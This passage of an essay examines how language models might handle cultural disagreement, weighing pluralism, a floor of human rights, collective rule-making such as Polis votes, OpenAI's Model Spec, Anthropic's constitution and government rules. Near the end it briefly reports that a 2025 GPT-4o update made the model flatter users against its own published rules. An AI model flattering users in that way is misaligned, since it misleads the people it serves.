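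Counting how many people hold a view does not help with the fan or with the question about wives, because a majority can be wrong about facts and about how to treat people.

### Saying whose custom it is

A system could always name the group that follows a custom, as in "brides in the United States usually wear white". This would turn a false generalisation into a true statement, and users could see whether it applies to them. It would also correct the habit of labelling only unfamiliar customs, if the system labelled American customs as consistently as Indian ones.

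The label is less useful for questions that aren't about conventions. Someone worried about a fan, or a woman asking whether she should obey her husband, needs more than a report of what people believe.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a language model to represent more than one set of values. It objects that post-training usually fits a model to the average person's preferences, which treats disagreement between people as noise.

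*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers:

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

An Overton-pluralistic model's response covers all of W(x). It would mention white, red and other usual colours if asked about wedding dresses, and present the main positions if asked whether euthanasia should be legal. This suits requests for advice, because it encourages people to think through the alternatives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that longer answers typically include a few perspectives, so ordinary post-training may already push models this way.

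The difficulty is deciding what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The belief about fans fails the first test but could have passed the second in South Korea. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and allow developers to add restrictions, for example for safety. But then the hard cases depend on those restrictions, which the definition of pluralism doesn't specify.

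*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can faithfully answer from whatever perspective someone gives it, such as a culture, a philosophy or a particular value. A wedding planner in Chennai could ask for answers that follow Tamil customs. The cultural prompting that Tao and colleagues tested and personalising a chatbot to one user are both attempts at this. The best argument for it is that a model with one fixed outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

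Someone still has to decide which perspectives to allow. A broad label such as "Russian" can also hide differences among the people it covers, as it did when an Anthropic model greatly overstated how many Russians disapprove of sex between unmarried adults. Checking a model's answers may not be enough to show that it has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how well models follow organisations' decision policies, found that in one domain, models with similar accuracy reached their decisions in very different ways. Steerable pluralism also doesn't determine how a model should answer a user who hasn't chosen a perspective.

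*Distributional pluralism* means that a model gives each answer as often as people in some group G would:

P(y | x, model) = P(y | x, G)

If 68% of the group would answer "white", the model would give that answer in 68% of its replies. Researchers need this when they use a model to try out a survey before giving it to people. A general chatbot that did this would reproduce harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a product like ChatGPT should match, but don't answer the question.

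*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three definitions leave out how societies organise values. Opinions about marriage, for example, come from people with different roles and unequal power. A survey would count a husband who thinks his wife should obey and a wife who disagrees as one response each, but the husband may be able to enforce his opinion at home. The paper draws on the sociologists George Herbert Mead and Pierre Bourdieu to argue that models should represent these roles and power relations. It also says that a system shouldn't bring up or act on every preference people express.

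### A floor of rights

Another approach lets customs vary as long as they meet a minimum standard based on harm or human rights. It is attractive mainly because people can agree that slavery is wrong without agreeing about weddings or manners. Governments have already negotiated such a standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 with no votes against. It gives men and women equal rights in marriage, so a rule that requires obedience only from wives conflicts with it.

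Critics have long questioned whether the standard is universal. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that the declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Eight countries abstained from the vote on it the next year, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the article on marriage. India later ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, but declared that it would apply two articles, including the one on marriage, in line with its policy of not interfering in communities' personal affairs without their consent.

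These objections don't show that the standard is wrong. The women in a society may want equal rights even if its government has reservations, which was Okin's point about letting leaders speak for a whole group. But developers can't claim that the standard is culturally neutral. It also needs interpretation, because human rights treaties mainly bind governments and none specifies what a chatbot should tell a woman who wants to obey her husband.

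Ranking the four questions by harm produces a different order. A tourist who is told the wrong side of the road to drive on may die, while someone who is told the wrong colour for a dress may be embarrassed. So a developer who cares about harm should make the system ask drivers which country they are in, even though driving on the left violates nobody's rights.

### A fair procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that developers shouldn't try to find the true morality and build it into AI. People reasonably disagree about morality, and a company that imposed its own answer on everyone would dominate them even if that answer were right. He proposed looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

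Gabriel discussed three ways to choose principles. The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, perhaps including human rights. The second is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be American or Iranian would have good reason to reject a model that served only Americans well. The third is to combine people's opinions by voting or discussion.

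Companies have tried the third. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per statement. The organisers used Polis, a program that groups people by how they vote and looks for statements that every group supports. Roughly, it scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees.

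Suppose that 80% of participants belong to one group and 20% to another. The table compares two statements.

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.095 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple vote would rank A first, but Polis ranks B first. This protects a minority if its members vote differently enough for Polis to detect them.

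Anthropic trained a model on the statements with broad support. About half of the ideas in them matched those in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. The new model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as a model trained on that constitution, and showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. Anthropic left out statements that divided the groups, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights, so the method gives no guidance on the questions where people disagree most.

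OpenAI has paid for similar experiments. In one, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's response to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants explained what they cared about and judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if it didn't favour their own value.

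In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It reported that people mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they didn't. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, so the participants had an advisory role.

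The main weakness of relying on a procedure is that somebody has to decide who takes part, what they discuss and how to count their answers, and those decisions can determine the result. A thousand Americans, for example, can't fairly choose defaults for India. But even a representative sample of Indians might well vote for a rule that wives should obey their husbands, and a developer who rejected that result would be applying a floor of rights as well as a procedure.

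### Does a system need a standpoint?

Every rule so far leaves some choices to the developer, and a popular argument holds that this is unavoidable. The philosopher Donna Haraway argued in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that everyone sees the world from some position, and that people who claim otherwise are hiding theirs. Sorensen and colleagues cite her when they concede that pluralism "may never be completely neutral", although they think it can be fairer than giving a single answer. Even a list of wedding colours has to put one first, and refusing to answer also has consequences.

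This argument justifies having some default, but not any particular one, because "we had to choose something" is an equally good defence of white and red. It also doesn't justify keeping the choice secret. A mapmaker has to put some part of the world in the centre of the map, but can still tell readers which projection the map uses, and has no excuse for leaving out Africa. Likewise, the need for a standpoint can't justify a model that has less information about Iran than about the United States, or that gives a false answer about fans.

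### The four questions under each rule

The table shows what a system would answer under each rule if the user named no country.

| Rule | Side of the road | Wedding dress | Can a fan kill? | Should a wife obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | No default | No default | Depends on the source of the gold answer | Accurate reports of opinion, no advice |
| Most common answer | Right | Depends on whom the developer counts | Whatever most people believe | Whatever most people believe |
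| Name the group | Left in Britain, right in France | White in the United States, often red in India | Many South Koreans have thought so | Most Indians think so |
| Overton pluralism | Both, with places | Several colours | No, and perhaps also yes | Yes and no, with reasons |
| Steerable pluralism | No default | No default | Yes, for a user who chooses that standpoint | Depends on the user's standpoint |
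| Distributional pluralism | Right in about two thirds of replies | Each colour as often as people name it | Yes, as often as people believe it | Yes, as often as people agree |
| Floor of harm or rights | Ask for the country | Any colour | No | Not as a duty for wives alone |
| Fair procedure | Participants decide | Participants decide | Participants decide | Participants decide |

No rule in the table answers all four questions well. Naming the group works for the questions about roads and dresses but doesn't give the worried sleeper an answer. A floor of rights and harm works well for three of the questions, but it would allow a system to tell people everywhere that brides wear white.

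The rules also conflict with each other. Overton pluralism requires a model to include the view that wives should obey their husbands if enough people hold it, but a floor of rights counts against presenting that view as equally good. Steerable pluralism would let a user choose the standpoint of someone who fears electric fans. The model would then confirm a false belief that a rule based on harm would have it correct. The result of a vote could conflict with any of the other rules.

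According to Dhingra, one rule isn't enough because whether varied answers are good depends on the purpose of the task. Variety is usually a fault in factual answers and in safety, but an advantage when a system represents different cultures. One request can have several purposes. Someone who asks how to manage severe pain needs both consistent facts about dosage and a range of possible treatments. Yejin Choi similarly told TIME that there is no single objective to optimise for, because values differ even between generations in one community.

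A developer could therefore apply different rules to different questions. Where evidence settles the matter, the system would give the answer the evidence supports. Where the answer depends on place, it would say which place its answer applies to, or ask which place the user means. Where a belief would restrict or demean someone, it would report the belief without endorsing it, and uphold a minimum set of rights. But people won't always agree on which kind a question is. Someone who believes that God requires wives to obey may regard that as a fact, and "many people believe this" will seem evasive to them.

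### What OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen

OpenAI's rules combine several of these approaches. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that greater intelligence won't make such rules unnecessary, because models often face questions with no moral answer that everyone can accept. The document gives instructions different levels of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm. Two kinds of default rank below them. A model may depart from a guideline, such as one about tone, because of a hint in the conversation, but may depart from stronger defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only if someone explicitly asks.

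The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One change that matters for culture is a new default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The word "relevant" doesn't specify whose norms apply when a user hasn't mentioned a country.

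The other change is a section on using context, such as earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, lists the section's main principles. The model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, the model should state its assumption or ask. If a user asks how it used the context, it should answer accurately. A model that guesses from the name of a shop that someone is French could therefore give temperatures in Celsius, but would have to disclose the guess if asked.

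Newsroom America reports that people can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that it shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. So a user's apparent nationality may reasonably affect the units in an answer, but shouldn't affect whether the model approves of obedient wives. It is less clear how this applies to questions about manners, where describing a custom is hard to separate from approving of it.

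An earlier version of the Model Spec, dated 27 October 2025, told the model to answer most moral questions by describing laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a side, much as Overton pluralism would require (OpenAI, 2025). But the model was to state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. That version didn't specify whether requiring wives to obey their husbands counts as such a violation.

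One of its examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value these councils and mentions that some of their rulings conflict with human rights standards. The rejected answer adds that modern courts should probably replace them, which OpenAI considered judgmental. Similarly, a model asked about obedience in marriage might describe the custom and the criticism of it without judging it.

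The October 2025 version also told the model to give each viewpoint attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards differ for the belief about fans, which many people accepted without good evidence. A separate instruction to rely on evidence for factual questions would resolve that case. Evidence often can't settle moral questions, so acceptance matters more there, and it makes a difference whether the model considers acceptance in one country or worldwide.

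OpenAI also promised that localisation in its consumer products would never override anything above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. This promise is one of its "red-line principles", which are unchanged in the new version, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ChatGPT may therefore adopt local manners in South Korea but shouldn't become less truthful there. The promise doesn't bind other companies that build products on OpenAI's models. For instance, the October 2025 version let a developer instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and users might not find out about it.

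Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they help little in hard cases. The models also don't always follow the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behaviour. For example, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, which the Model Spec prohibited.

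Anthropic relies less on rules and more on character and judgment, and Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec has widened this contrast. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive political and social issues. The constitution also rules out false balance, so where the evidence is clear, as it would be in the fan example, Claude should generally state it plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it.

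According to the same document, Claude should be wary of flattening the world's diversity and should act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. This resembles Gabriel's search for principles that people with different beliefs can share, except that Claude has to judge for itself what those people could accept. The guidance is a reason not to present white as the only colour for a bride. But it doesn't give a fixed rule about whose customs come first, and there may be no answer that people who disagree about wives and husbands could all accept.

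### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order thus allows a standpoint if the developer discloses it, which is similar to the rule of naming the group.

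Truthfulness would require a correct answer about fans. The order doesn't mention foreign customs, and an American default about weddings probably doesn't count as an ideological judgment under it. It isn't clear what neutrality means for questions about wives, since one person may regard equality in marriage as a basic right and another may regard it as an ideology. The order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so it reflects a particular view of what counts as neutral. It covers only government purchases, but a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

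China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, put official values ahead of neutrality. They require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of 12 that includes equality, harmony and patriotism. The measures prohibit content that threatens national unity or promotes ethnic hatred. They also require providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, nationality, region and sex when choosing training data and running the service.

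A chatbot that told Chinese women to obey their husbands could therefore break the rule on discrimination. Another provision requires providers to respect social morality, which people could cite to defend traditional family roles. The measures don't specify the colour of the wedding dress. They also don't apply to services that Chinese companies offer only abroad, so they can't settle which culture such a service should treat as the default.

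UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It asks governments to promote access to AI systems with locally relevant content, to respect cultural diversity and the use of many languages, and to examine how translation programs and voice assistants affect the finer points of human language. The Recommendation goes further towards equal coverage than the American order or the Chinese measures.

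The recommendation combines respect for cultural diversity with human rights as a minimum standard, and it says governments should make sure that AI systems don't reproduce gender stereotypes. A system could report that many people expect wives to obey their husbands and still follow the recommendation, as long as it didn't present this as the proper role of women. The recommendation sets no minimum level of accuracy for any culture and doesn't say whether a system should ask users where they live, list several customs or start from the most common one.
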